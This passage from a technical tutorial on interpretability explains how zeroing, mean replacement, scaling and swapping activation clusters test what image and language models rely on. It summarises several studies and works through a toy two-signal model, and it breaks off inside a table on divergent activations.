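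Li and Subramani tested how much the choice between zero and the mean matters. They studied five language models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, multiple-choice science questions and working out which of two people in a sentence received an object. For each task they looked for a *circuit*, the parts of the model responsible for the behaviour. They estimated every part's influence on each of 1,000 examples and kept the parts that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of them.

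They did this at two levels of detail. The coarse circuits were made up of attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process each word's activation separately. The fine circuits were made up of single neurons inside the MLP blocks. Li and Subramani then removed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks, once with zeroing and once with mean replacement. This gave 180 pairs of accuracy drops for each kind of circuit.

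The accuracy drops under zeroing and mean replacement had a correlation of 0.97 for the coarse circuits and 0.86 or 0.80 for the neuron circuits, depending on the method used to estimate influence. The drops were also close in average size. To account for the harm that removing any components might do, Li and Subramani subtracted the drop caused by removing a random set of equal size, then divided by the original accuracy. By this measure, the main method's coarse circuits scored 0.56 under zeroing and 0.59 under mean replacement, and its neuron circuits scored 0.49 under both. The biggest differences were in the neuron circuits that the other method found in two Llama models, where scores of 0.48 and 0.49 fell to 0.39 and 0.36.

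Zeroing and mean replacement also led to the same conclusion about how specific the circuits are to their tasks. Zeroing a task's own coarse circuit hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing other tasks' circuits did, and the gap under mean replacement was 1.6 points. A large drop after removing a coarse circuit is therefore weak evidence that the circuit is specific to that task. Neuron circuits were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 points under zeroing and 36.1 under mean replacement.

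This is reassuring for anyone who has only zeroed components, but it may not apply to concept clusters. When an edit removes many large components and most of the accuracy disappears, the choice of inserted value has less effect. The inserted value matters more in the two-signal model, where the edit replaces a single cue and a zero is itself evidence. Running both edits takes little compute, and a disagreement between their results is a sign of spoofing.

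Li and Subramani also repeated the experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, leaving the rest of each activation unchanged. Their results show that a fixed cluster can miss features the model relies on. In the task of naming the person who received an object, they zeroed the 256 features that recurred across examples, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead zeroed the most influential 10% of features separately for each example, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

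### Weakening a cluster by degrees

Scaling the cue in the two-signal model changes the score to c + 4sa − 2. Examples with a = 0 stay exactly as they were, since any multiple of 0 is 0. For examples with a = 1, the result depends on the factor:

| Factor s | Prediction when a = 1 | Accuracy on all examples |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.75 | always +1 | 90% |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 | follows c | 85% |
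| Below 0.25 | always −1 | 50% |

Strengthening the cue, or weakening it by a fifth, would not change any prediction, although the model relies on the cue completely. In the middle range, the model uses the core signal for half of the examples and still predicts −1 for the rest, so accuracy never equals the 80% that mean replacement gives.

To avoid relying on a single scaling factor, the experimenter can repeat the edit for a series of values of s and plot the output against s, which gives a *response curve*. For this model, the accuracy curve is flat, then has two steps. With real data, the steps come at different factors for different inputs, so the accuracy curve is usually smoother, but it can still be flat near s = 1 if the network is confident. The score is more sensitive to the edit than the label is. At s = 0.8, every example with a = 1 has lost 0.8 from its score, even though no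 label has changed.

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, traced such curves for older language models from the GPT-2 family. They multiplied whole activation vectors, rather than the contributions of single concepts, by 1 + βα. Each location in the network has its own α, and β sets the strength of all the edits. At β = 0 the model is unchanged, and reversing the sign of β reverses the edits. They trained the values of α so that β = 1 would favour the correct answer and β = −1 the wrong one, while leaving other words unaffected and changing few locations. In an example with 48 layers and 19 words, this required training 912 numbers, compared with 1,459,200 for a method that adds a vector at every location.

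On two simple tasks, scaling was about as effective as adding vectors, so the model's existing activations contained directions that could switch the answer when they became stronger or weaker. But training selected the edits for switching the answer, so their success alone does not show that the model normally decides at those locations. Stoehr and colleagues acknowledge that edits elsewhere may work equally well.

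### Choosing factors from the data

A curve can cover any range of factors, but only part of it shows how the network treats ordinary inputs. Among the four patches in the earlier example, the greatest strength of water is about 1.2. The wing-over-water patch has a strength of 1, so factors up to about 1.2 keep it within the range of the data. A factor of 5 would show how the network responds to five times as much water as a typical water patch contains, which real images never contain.

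Guo and colleagues tested how quickly the response changes outside the observed range. They added various amounts of a feature's direction to the activation and compared the actual effect on the output with the effect predicted from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes for a tiny movement of the activation. For an edit Δ and an output F with gradient ∇F, the predicted effect is Δ · ∇F, which is exact if the response is a straight line.

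For small additions (a quarter of the feature score's standard deviation), the typical ratio of actual to predicted effect was between 1.000 and 1.001 in all four models. When the addition was as large as the feature's greatest observed activation, the prediction still had the right sign in nearly all cases. At five times that size, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases. The presence or absence of a strong response to an extreme edit can therefore be a poor guide to what happens at normal strengths.

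The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A score based on statistical association ranked one feature first for this kind of question, but zeroing it barely changed the probability. Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, but the wider comparison supports the same conclusion. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe.

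Scaling also cannot add a concept to an input that lacks it. Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, avoided this limit by setting concept strengths directly to values from the data. They studied a detector that classifies face images as real or fake and was trained on a dataset with four kinds of manipulation. They extracted 16 concepts from one of the network's later layers using the method of Doumanoglou and colleagues, which finds separate directions for measuring and changing a concept. They named the concepts after the parts of the face where they appeared, such as "real nose" and "fake mouth".

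For each concept, they computed a high and a low quantile of its strength over the dataset, near the top and bottom of the observed range. To add a concept, they copied the locations where it was active in another image and set its strength there to the high value. To remove one, they set its strength to the low value. They edited only concepts to which the detector was very sensitive (an absolute score above 0.9), and skipped any that already agreed with the target class.

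They tried this on 20 images, five for each combination of true and predicted class. On average, the edits moved the scores towards the opposite class, both for images first classified as real and for those first classified as fake. In one fake image, removing concepts such as "fake mouth" and "fake skin" and adding "real eyes" changed the prediction. In a larger test, adding or removing chosen concepts corrected 99.8% of the detector's mistakes. When they gave one image all the concept strengths of another, the prediction matched that of the second image in 87.34% of cases. Two test images drawn at random would have the same label about 66% of the time, because about 78% of the test images are fake.

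The transfer result is good evidence that the 16 concepts together carry much of the information the detector uses. The 99.8% is weaker evidence about any one concept, because Vanian and colleagues chose edits that should push towards the right answer and could combine several of them. They also report no comparison with equally large edits in random directions. A detector can also be highly sensitive to a concept that plays little or no part in its ordinary decisions. One concept had a sensitivity score of 0.98 for the class "real" although it was not active in any image.

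### Removing shortcuts from image models

Several studies have used zeroing to repair image classifiers that rely on shortcuts. These repairs also provide evidence about reliance, because the weights stay fixed and any change in a prediction must come from the edit. The studies measure accuracy by group, on test sets that include images where the shortcut suggests the wrong label.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, started without labels for the shortcut. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to find concepts in patches of audit images. For each image that the network misclassified, they then computed the change in the activation that would reduce the error fastest and recorded which concepts it added or removed. A network that relies on the background will mistake a waterbird on land for a landbird, and adding water to the activation would correct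 this error. It will also mistake a landbird on water for a waterbird, and removing water would correct that. Concepts that fit both patterns get a high score.

Vitry and colleagues zeroed every concept that scored above 0.55, about four on Waterbirds. They chose zero because these concepts are absent from many images. They then rescaled the activation to its original length. Only a linear layer follows, so the rescaling can change a prediction only through that layer's bias terms.

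Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the model CLIP in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*. CLIP represents images and texts as vectors in the same space, so it can classify a photograph without further training by checking whether its vector is closer to that of "a waterbird" or "a landbird". Zhao and colleagues split the image vectors into 50 concepts and compared these with short descriptions of birds on various backgrounds. If a concept's best-matching descriptions shared a background but named different birds, they counted it as a background concept and set its strength to zero.

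In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) used a small set of images labelled for both class and shortcut. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a late layer, found the 1% of features whose activity correlated most with the shortcut, and set them to zero. They tested this method on Waterbirds and on skin photographs with the bandage shortcut that Kuhn and colleagues had studied.

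| Study | Model and data | Worst group before | After removal | Comparison edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitry and colleagues | ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% (random concepts removed) |
| Vitry and colleagues | ResNet-50, CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% (random concepts removed) |
| Zhao and colleagues | CLIP, Waterbirds | 38.1% | 60.7% | 39.0% (no concepts removed) |
| Zhao and colleagues | CLIP, CelebA | 74.2% | 75.1% | 74.9% (no concepts removed) |
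| Ahsan and colleagues | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 83.3% | none |
| Ahsan and colleagues | ResNet-50, skin images | 33.5% | 74.9% | none |

Ahsan and colleagues' results in the table are for 25 labelled images per group. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Vitry and colleagues treated gender as the shortcut, and Zhao and colleagues treated glasses as the shortcut.

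The Waterbirds results give the best evidence of reliance. Vitry and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points by removing selected concepts, while removing the same number of random concepts lowered it slightly. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt the image vector from their concepts, leaving out whatever the concepts did not capture. Rebuilding alone changed worst-group accuracy by less than one point, and removing the background concepts accounts for the other 21.7 points of the change. For CLIP on CelebA, the same comparison leaves a difference of only 0.2 points, too small to be a real sign of reliance on glasses. Zhao and colleagues edited CLIP's final image vector, so their test concerns the comparison between image and text rather than any earlier computation.

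Ahsan and colleagues also replaced the activation with a reconstruction, but their main comparison is with the original network. Accuracy rose sharply as they began to zero features, which suggests that the reconstruction alone does not explain the gain. On Waterbirds, accuracy then stayed level until they had zeroed more than 70% of the features. They read this as a sign that shortcut and core features are well separated. But because accuracy was about the same whether they removed a few features or most of them, one cannot tell from the curve which of those features the network relied on.

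The size of a gain in accuracy measures how well an edit repairs a network, but it is a less reliable measure of how much the network relied on the concept. After the edit by Vitry and colleagues, the network still misclassified over a third of the worst group. Part of the background may have survived in other concepts or in the remainder, and some of the removed concepts may have contained parts of birds. One of their less common background concepts responded both to autumn leaves and to a wing with a leaf-like pattern. Comparisons with retraining measure only repair. With 25 labelled skin images per group, retraining the last layer brought worst-group accuracy to 20.6%, compared with 74.9% from zeroing features, but with 200 per group the two methods were almost equal.

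A gain in accuracy also doesn't establish what the removed concept was. On CelebA, the concepts that Vitry and colleagues removed had only a weak statistical association with gender, and their typical patches showed hair length, eyes and lips. Removing them raised worst-group accuracy by 10.4 points, but the results for random concepts varied so widely (45.4% ± 17.9) that the comparison is less clear than on Waterbirds. The result supports the claim that the network relies on those particular directions, but not that it represents gender as one concept and uses it.

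The method failed to repair the network on a third dataset, made up of handwritten digits whose colours usually match their class. Worst-group accuracy was 31.2% before the edit and between 15.0% and 30.4% after it, depending on which images Vitry and colleagues used to find the concepts. Random removal lowered it further, to between 4.6% and 19.1%. The network did rely on colour, but Vitry and colleagues suspect that its colour directions also carried information about the digit's shape. Removing the suspected concepts also lowered worst-group accuracy in networks trained without the colour shortcut, from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%. A fall in accuracy after zeroing therefore shows that the network used something in the cluster, but that may have been the digit's shape rather than its colour.

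## Swapping clusters between examples

Zeroing, mean replacement and scaling insert values that the experimenter sets or computes, whereas a *swap* inserts the value from another input. For example, an experimenter can run the network on a photograph of a duck on a lake, but replace the background part of the activation with the one from a photograph of a forest. If the network relies on the background, its prediction should move towards "landbird". Huang and Chang made this kind of swap when they copied tokens between images of black shapes.

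### From donor to recipient

The input that supplies the value is the *donor*, and the input that receives it is the *recipient*. The experimenter takes these steps:

1. Run the network on the donor up to the chosen layer and record the cluster's contribution, m_d.
2. Run the network on the recipient up to the same layer, which gives the activation h and the cluster's contribution m.
3. Replace h with h′ = h − m + m_d.
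4. Run the remaining layers on h′ and record the output.
5. Compare it with the recipient's unedited output, and repeat for other pairs.

The swap leaves the rest of h, including the remainder r, unchanged. Mean replacement uses the same formula, but with an average over many examples instead of a single example.

In the four-patch example, let the wing-over-water patch (6, 7) be the recipient and the feather patch (1, 4) the donor. The donor's water strength is only about 0.04, so the swap removes nearly all the water from the recipient, leaving about (1.2, 5.1). Swapping in the opposite direction gives the feather patch the full water contribution, which scaling could not have done, and moves it to about (5.8, 5.9).

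In the coordinate form of the swap, the cluster is a set of neurons, and the experimenter overwrites those entries of h with the donor's. Overwriting only the first entry of (6, 7) with that of (1, 4) gives (1, 7). This removes the water but raises the strength of feathers from 1 to about 1.4, because that strength also depends on the first entry. Each entry comes from a real input, but the network may never produce the two together.

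If the cluster is a set of directions, the swap takes the subspace form

h′ = h + P(h_d − h),

where h_d is the donor's activation and P is a projection, a matrix that keeps the part of a vector lying along the chosen directions and drops the rest. Researchers usually use an orthogonal projection, which measures a concept along the same directions in which it changes the activation. Water and feathers are not at right angles in the example, so a difference in feathers between the two patches would affect how much water such a swap moves.

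### Interchange interventions

The edit comes from research on *causal abstraction*, which tests whether a network carries out a simpler algorithm that a person can write down. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) calls the swap an *interchange intervention* and credits it to work by Geiger and colleagues from 2020. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects one part holds the sum of the first two. The recipient is 1 + 2 + 3 and the donor is 4 + 5 + 6. If the researcher is right, swapping in the donor's activations for that part should change the output from 6 to 12, because 4 + 5 replaces 1 + 2 while the recipient's 3 remains.

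Papers often call the recipient the "base" and the donor the "source", as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) does. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses the subspace form and calls it *distributed interchange intervention*. The usual measure of success is *interchange intervention accuracy*, which *PLOT* (2026) defines as the fraction of pairs in which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap.

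Interchange intervention accuracy differs from ordinary accuracy, which compares the output with the recipient's true label. In the two-signal model, the network's output after a swap of the cue always matches that of the algorithm "predict the class that the cue points to", so interchange intervention accuracy for this algorithm is 100% even when most of the predictions are wrong. An auditor who only wants to know whether a classifier relies on the background can use the same edit without proposing a complete algorithm.

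Swapping inserts a value that the network computed for a real input, whereas a zero or a mean might not be such a value. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only interventions that insert values computed for real inputs.

### Donor rules in the two-signal model

After a swap of the cue, the two-signal model's score is c + 4a′ − 2, where a′ is the donor's cue. The prediction now follows a′, so accuracy is simply the share of pairs in which the donor's cue points to the recipient's class. That share depends on how the experimenter picks the donors:

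| Donor | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Predictions changed | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class as the recipient | 9% | 9% | 18% | 90% |
| Random | 45% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Other class | 81% | 1% | 82% | 10% |
| Opposite cue value | 90% | 10% | 100% | 10% |

When the donor is from the same class, its cue points to the right class 90% of the time, just as the recipient's own cue did. Swapping therefore cannot lower accuracy, however heavily the model relies on the cue. The reliance shows only in the changed predictions, which leave accuracy the same because as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. When the donor is from the other class, the cue is usually misleading and the model is usually wrong. Every row uses the same model, so an accuracy of 10% does not indicate heavier reliance than an accuracy of 50%.

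Because c and a are independent within each class, swapping in the cue from a random donor leaves each recipient with its usual core signal and a cue unrelated to its class. A shifted test set in which the cue is unrelated to the label contains the same mixture, so the later part of the model scores 50% on both. The auditor can therefore obtain the shifted-test score from ordinary data.

This no longer works if c and a are related within a class. Suppose that birds on misleading backgrounds also tend to be harder to recognise, so that c is right in 85% of the examples where the cue is right but in only 35% of those where the cue is wrong, which still makes 80% overall. A model that uses only c scores 80% after random swaps of the cue. On new photographs with equal numbers of helpful and misleading backgrounds, the same model scores 60%, because half of the photographs show the harder birds.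 The swap correctly shows that the model does not rely on the cue, but the score after swapping is a poor predictor of the score on the new photographs. It would be a good predictor for composite images like those in Waterbirds, where a bird's background need not depend on how hard the bird is to recognise.

As with zeroing, accuracy may fall because the cluster contains some information about the bird. Experimenters can reduce this problem by choosing donors that resemble the recipient in everything except the concept.

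### Matching donors to recipients

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, studied which neurons help to distinguish AI-written from human-written text. They paired only texts from the same domain, so an AI-written news article could supply values to a human-written news article, but not to a Reddit post. Each class served once as the donor and once as the recipient.

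Blicharz and Grunwald ran the texts through BERT, an older language model, without changing its weights. At each of its 12 layers, they recorded the vector of a summary token, which gave 9,216 numbers per text. One probe selected between 53 and 92 of these numbers. A separate probe classified the texts using all 9,216, with an accuracy of 90.5% to 98.8%, depending on which of six language models had written the AI texts.

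Replacing the selected values in human-written texts with those from AI-written texts changed the class of 1.1% to 8.2% of the texts, 10 to 16 times the rate for random sets of the same size. The reverse swap changed the class of 0.7% to 5.7% of the AI-written texts, 7 to 12 times the random rate. The rates are low partly because the probe still used more than 9,000 unchanged numbers, many of which carry the same information.

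Replacing the same neurons' activations with their means lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six language models and by 1.06 points for the sixth. Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the signal is "easy to inject, hard to erase". Some of this contrast comes from their method, because the swap results count changes in one direction, while opposite changes cancel out in the accuracy figures. Mean replacement also moves the probe's score only about half as far, on average, as a swap with the other class, because the probe is linear and half of the texts were AI-written, which puts the mean halfway between the averages of the two classes.

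The swap also took place after BERT had finished running, in the list of numbers that the probe reads, so a new value at layer 3 could not affect layer 4. The experiment is good evidence about which numbers the detector's final step relies on, but it does not test how BERT computes them.

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) matched inputs one by one in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*. One of their systems steers a simulated aircraft that follows another. It computes its commands from four concepts: lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive. The following aircraft is always in either lead or lag pursuit, and always either climbing or diving.

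To measure the effect of going from climb to dive, they needed one donor that was climbing and another that was diving, both in the same kind of pursuit and similar to the test input. They drew each donor at random from the matching inputs within a fixed distance of the test input, with probability proportional to exp(−d²/2τ²), where d is the distance and τ sets how quickly the probability falls. An input at distance τ is about 61% as likely to be chosen as one at distance 0, and an input at 2τ is about 14% as likely. If no matching input was close enough, they used the nearest one.

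They always swapped "climb" and "dive" together, because switching off "climb" without switching on "dive" would describe an aircraft doing neither, which never occurs in the data. They swapped the other concepts one at a time and averaged over the possible orders, since the effect of one swap can depend on which others came before it.

Rountree and colleagues then measured how much each concept changed the commands when its own label stayed the same and another concept changed. A concept that is absent both before and after the change should have no effect. In an earlier design, absent concepts accounted for half of the total effect, even though the network recognised the two pairs of concepts with 91.2% and 98.2% accuracy. An effect spread evenly across the concepts would give the same share, because two of the four are always absent. In the network they designed to avoid this problem,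 the share was 5.5%. Accurate concept labels therefore do not guarantee that the value stored under a label contains only that concept.

Close matching needs a lot of data. For a classifier of 200 bird species with 112 visual attributes, Rountree and colleagues could not find enough inputs that differed in only one attribute, so they set the attributes to absent instead of swapping them.

### Swapping a background layer by layer

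The best match for a photograph is the same photograph with only the cue changed. Wang and Lu used such copies as donors to test how deep in a network a local swap can still undo the cue's effect. On Waterbirds, they kept every pixel of the bird and replaced the background with one from the opposite category. They also used UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars with two shortcuts: the background and an object placed near the car, each of which matches the type of car in 95% of the training images. They tested the two cues separately, replacing the background with one of the opposite type or erasing the object by restoring what was behind it.

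They describe all these copies as "cue-removed", but only the objects are removed. Moving a bird from a lake to a forest removes evidence for "waterbird" and adds evidence for "landbird", so the background tests measure the effect of reversing the cue, as in the last row of the table for the two-signal model.

Wang and Lu kept the pairs in which changing the cue lowered the score of the predicted class by at least 0.5. At each layer they then built the activation

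h′ = (1 − M) ⊙ h⁺ + M ⊙ h⁻,

where h⁺ comes from the original image and h⁻ from the copy. M is 1 at the cue's positions in the image and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The edited activation thus has the copy's values where the cue was and the original values everywhere else. After running the remaining layers, they calculated the *withdrawability* of the cue:

W = (original score − score after the swap) / (original score − score of the copy).

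All three scores are for the class the network predicted from the original image. If the score is 6 for the original, 2 for the copy and 3 after the swap, then W = 3/4, so the swap has undone three quarters of the cue's effect. A value near 0 means the swap has undone almost none of it.

W was high in early layers and then collapsed. Wang and Lu call the collapse *lock-in* and date it to the first layer at which W is 0.20 or less and stays there for at least three layers in a row. They express depth as a fraction, with 0 for the first layer they tested and 1 for the last:

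| Dataset | Network | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in | Middle half of the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 | 0.54 to 0.69 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 | 0.50 to 0.65 |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.71 |

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer with 12 blocks, so a depth of 0.57 is around the seventh block. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, so in its early layers each position receives information only from nearby positions. In 80% to 89% of the pairs that allowed the comparison, the difference between the original and the copy had spread well beyond the cue's positions before W collapsed. For a few layers, the cue had affected other positions, but the local swap could still undo most of its effect.

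After lock-in, the experimenter can no longer undo the cue's influence from the cue's original positions. Swapping the whole activation would still undo it at any layer, because the swap would reproduce the copy's prediction, so W would be 1 throughout. Some of this loss is built into the test on the vision transformer, because Wang and Lu never swapped the summary token, which gathers information from the whole image.

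Several controls support the result. Enlarging the swapped area postponed lock-in but did not prevent it. Neither donors with a different background of the same category nor swaps at random positions produced the same pattern. However, the random-position control is less useful for backgrounds because it needs an equally large area outside the cue, which doesn't exist if the background fills more than half of the image.

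Wang and Lu also repeated the test with backgrounds chosen regardless of label. Over 2,312 pairs, the depths of lock-in under the two donor rules had a rank correlation of 0.79 and a median difference of 0.11. The depths differed by more than 0.20 for about one pair in seven. The general pattern is therefore fairly robust to the choice of donor, but the exact depth for a single image is not.

A matched copy is not available when a classifier is in ordinary use, so Wang and Lu trained a small module to estimate what the activation would be without the cue. In all four combinations of dataset and network, worst-group accuracy was 6.1 to 8.6 points higher with the module at its best layer before lock-in than at its best layer after lock-in. They used the true label to choose the best layer for each image, and there are more layers before lock-in than after, so part of the gap may come from having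 more layers to choose from.

In the finished method, a second small network picks the layer for each image. Averaged over the two architectures, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars. But the module also trained on the class labels, so it could have learned to improve the predictions in ways other than removing the cue. The swaps with real copies are therefore clearer evidence that the classifier relies on the cue.

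### Swapping a task in a language model

In a language model, a donor can supply a task instead of a background. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B donor prompts with 12 examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new query. The recipient prompts had the same query, but their examples had been altered, for instance by shuffling the answers, so that they no longer showed a consistent relation.

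They made the swap at layer 30 of 32. To find the directions that carry the relation, they looked for those along which the activations varied together with the target outputs, and kept enough of them to cover 98% of this shared variation. In the main run, this took 73 of the 4,096 dimensions. They then used the subspace form of the swap on these 73 dimensions, on the other 4,023, and on the whole activation:

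| Part taken from the donor | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Concept subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Complementary subspace | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole activation | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |

The gap is between 40.0% and the 66.0% that the model reached with intact examples. The much larger complementary subspace restored nothing on its own, so the size of the edit cannot explain the result. However, adding the complement to the concept subspace raised the restored share from 78.8% to 98.1%, so the complement's effect depends on what the concept subspace contains.

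Tang and colleagues also swapped activations in the concept subspace between two intact prompts with different relations. The model then gave the answer for the donor prompt's relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.5% without a swap. Swapping a random subspace of the same size gave 2.3%, and swapping one estimated from an unrelated task gave 3.3%, so the effect is specific to the concept subspace.

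It is less certain what the directions represent, because the model may already have worked out its answer by layer 30. Suppose the recipient is a question about the capital of France and the donor is a question about the language of France. The model would say "French" whether the swap carried the instruction "name the language" or the finished answer "French". A donor question about the language of Japan would distinguish the two, because the instruction would still lead to "French" but the finished answer would be "Japanese". Swapping random or unrelated subspaces cannot distinguish them.

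Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, chose donor prompts to rule out such alternatives. The study looked for attention heads that carry a computation, such as addition, in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. If a head carries the instruction to add, copying its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. Quirke compared this swap with two others, one from a donor that required the same computation as the recipient in a different form, and one from a donor that required a different computation with the same answer.

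A group of five attention heads in Qwen2.5 7B looked promising. Zeroing them cut the probability of the right answer to about 15% of its original value on questions about clock times, but to no less than about 62% on any other type of question. Probes could identify the type of task from the heads' activations. Restoring the leading head's original output over the prompt reversed 82% of the damage caused by removing that head.

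Quirke then copied that head's output from a time-addition prompt (the donor) into a time-subtraction prompt (the recipient). The log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as likely. In a control where the donor required the same computation as the recipient, the rise was larger, at 1.338. The head was therefore apparently carrying general information about the donor prompt rather than the instruction to add.

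The other tests also failed to show a clean transfer. In Quirke's main comparison, restoring the output of eight heads or groups of heads over the prompt could largely repair the effect of removing them. For five of the eight, the swap barely moved the donor's answer or moved it in the wrong direction. For the other three, the controls had effects similar to the swap's. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

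These failures do not show that the models lack a transferable representation of the task. Quirke checked the method on a direction already known to carry a task in Qwen. Adding this direction raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at 0% when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The main tests also used prompts with explicit instructions, so the method may be unable to detect a task representation in them.

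The two studies are compatible because they replaced very different amounts of information. Tang and colleagues swapped directions of the model's whole activation just before the output, where the contributions of many earlier components are combined. Quirke swapped the output of only one to five heads, and the rest of the model still had access to the recipient's original instruction.

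## Checking that edited activations resemble natural ones

Editing activations lets an experimenter use ordinary photographs or sentences instead of specially made ones. But even when the input is ordinary, the edit may give later layers activations that no real input would produce. The response of those layers may then be weak evidence of how the network normally works.

### Two meanings of "in-distribution"

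An in-distribution input is ordinary data. An edited activation is in-distribution, or natural, if the network could have produced it on such an input. It is *divergent* if it is unlike any activation the network produces on real inputs. Zeroing, mean replacement, scaling and swapping can all produce divergent activations, even though they start from in-distribution inputs.

A cluster's new value can also be natural by itself but unnatural in combination with the rest of the activation. Suppose a network's training images show every waterbird on water. A duck's activation and a forest background's contribution are each natural, but no training image combines them, so swapping the forest into the duck's activation creates a combination outside the training distribution. That may be acceptable in a test for shortcuts, because the experimenter wants to know what happens when the bird and the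 background disagree, and a real photograph of a duck in a forest would produce a similar activation. This reasoning doesn't apply if no photograph could produce the edited activation.

In the two-signal model, where c is the core signal and a is the cue, one can check each edit exactly:

| Edit to the cue | Does the new value occur in the data? | Does it occur with both values of c? | Does it favour a class? |
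|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing (a = 0) | yes | yes | yes, always −1 |
| Mean replacement (a = 0.5) | no | no | no |
| Swap with a random donor | yes | yes | yes, but each class equally often |

The swap produces only combinations that occur in the data, though at different frequencies. a and c point to different classes in 26% of ordinary examples and in 50% of examples after random swaps.

Being natural and being neutral are therefore separate requirements. Here, zeroing meets only the first and mean replacement only the second. The unnatural value, 0.5, does no harm in the two-signal model because the model only adds its signals and takes the sign of the sum. A network with more complicated later layers might respond to 0.5 in a way it never responds to 0 or 1.

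Averages are especially likely to be unnatural if the natural activations lie on a curve. If a network arranges dates on a circle, the average over the year lies near the centre, far from the activation for any date. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes an edit that avoids this problem by moving the activation along the curved surface on which natural activations lie, instead of in a straight line through the space between them.

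### How swaps produce divergent activations

A swap can produce a divergent activation even if both inputs are ordinary. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved this with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose each activation has two entries, and the activations of one class fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, the donor is at (r, 0) and the recipient at (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. Overwriting the recipient's first entry with the donor's gives (r, r), which is well outside the disc, at a distance of √(r² + r²), or about 1.41r, from the centre.

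The same thing can happen with almost any shape. Grant and colleagues showed that a set of activations is safe from this problem only if every value of each entry can occur with every combination of values of the others. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes have this property. When a set lacks it, some swaps will land outside the set, but not necessarily most. If activations were spread evenly over the disc, only about 9% of swaps between random pairs would land outside it.

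To see whether divergence occurs in practice, Grant and colleagues examined three methods in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

- *Mean-difference patching* adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions.
- A sparse autoencoder replaces each activation with its reconstruction.
- *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses gradient descent to find directions along which a swap produces the output that a proposed algorithm predicts.

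They measured divergence with the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance the points of one group must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, edited activations were farther from natural ones than two groups of natural activations were from each other. The autoencoder's reconstructions diverged even though they were not meant to change any concept, which supports leaving the remainder r in place when editing a cluster.

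### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence does not by itself invalidate an experiment. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and an edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, the layer's output stays the same. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless. In another of their examples, the later layers use only the sign of a variable. A swap may then combine a value of 1 with other activity that normally accompanies a value of 3, but the output is the same because both values are positive.

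Whether divergence from natural activations is harmless depends on the claim being tested. A change that does not affect the final output may still alter an intermediate layer, which matters to anyone studying that layer.

*Pernicious* divergence produces its effect through a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues constructed a small example with activations (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) and three units in the next layer. The units compute

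0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5,  h₂ − 0.5,  and  h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄,

and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. There are two natural activations for each class. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds it to the activations of class B:

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
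|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
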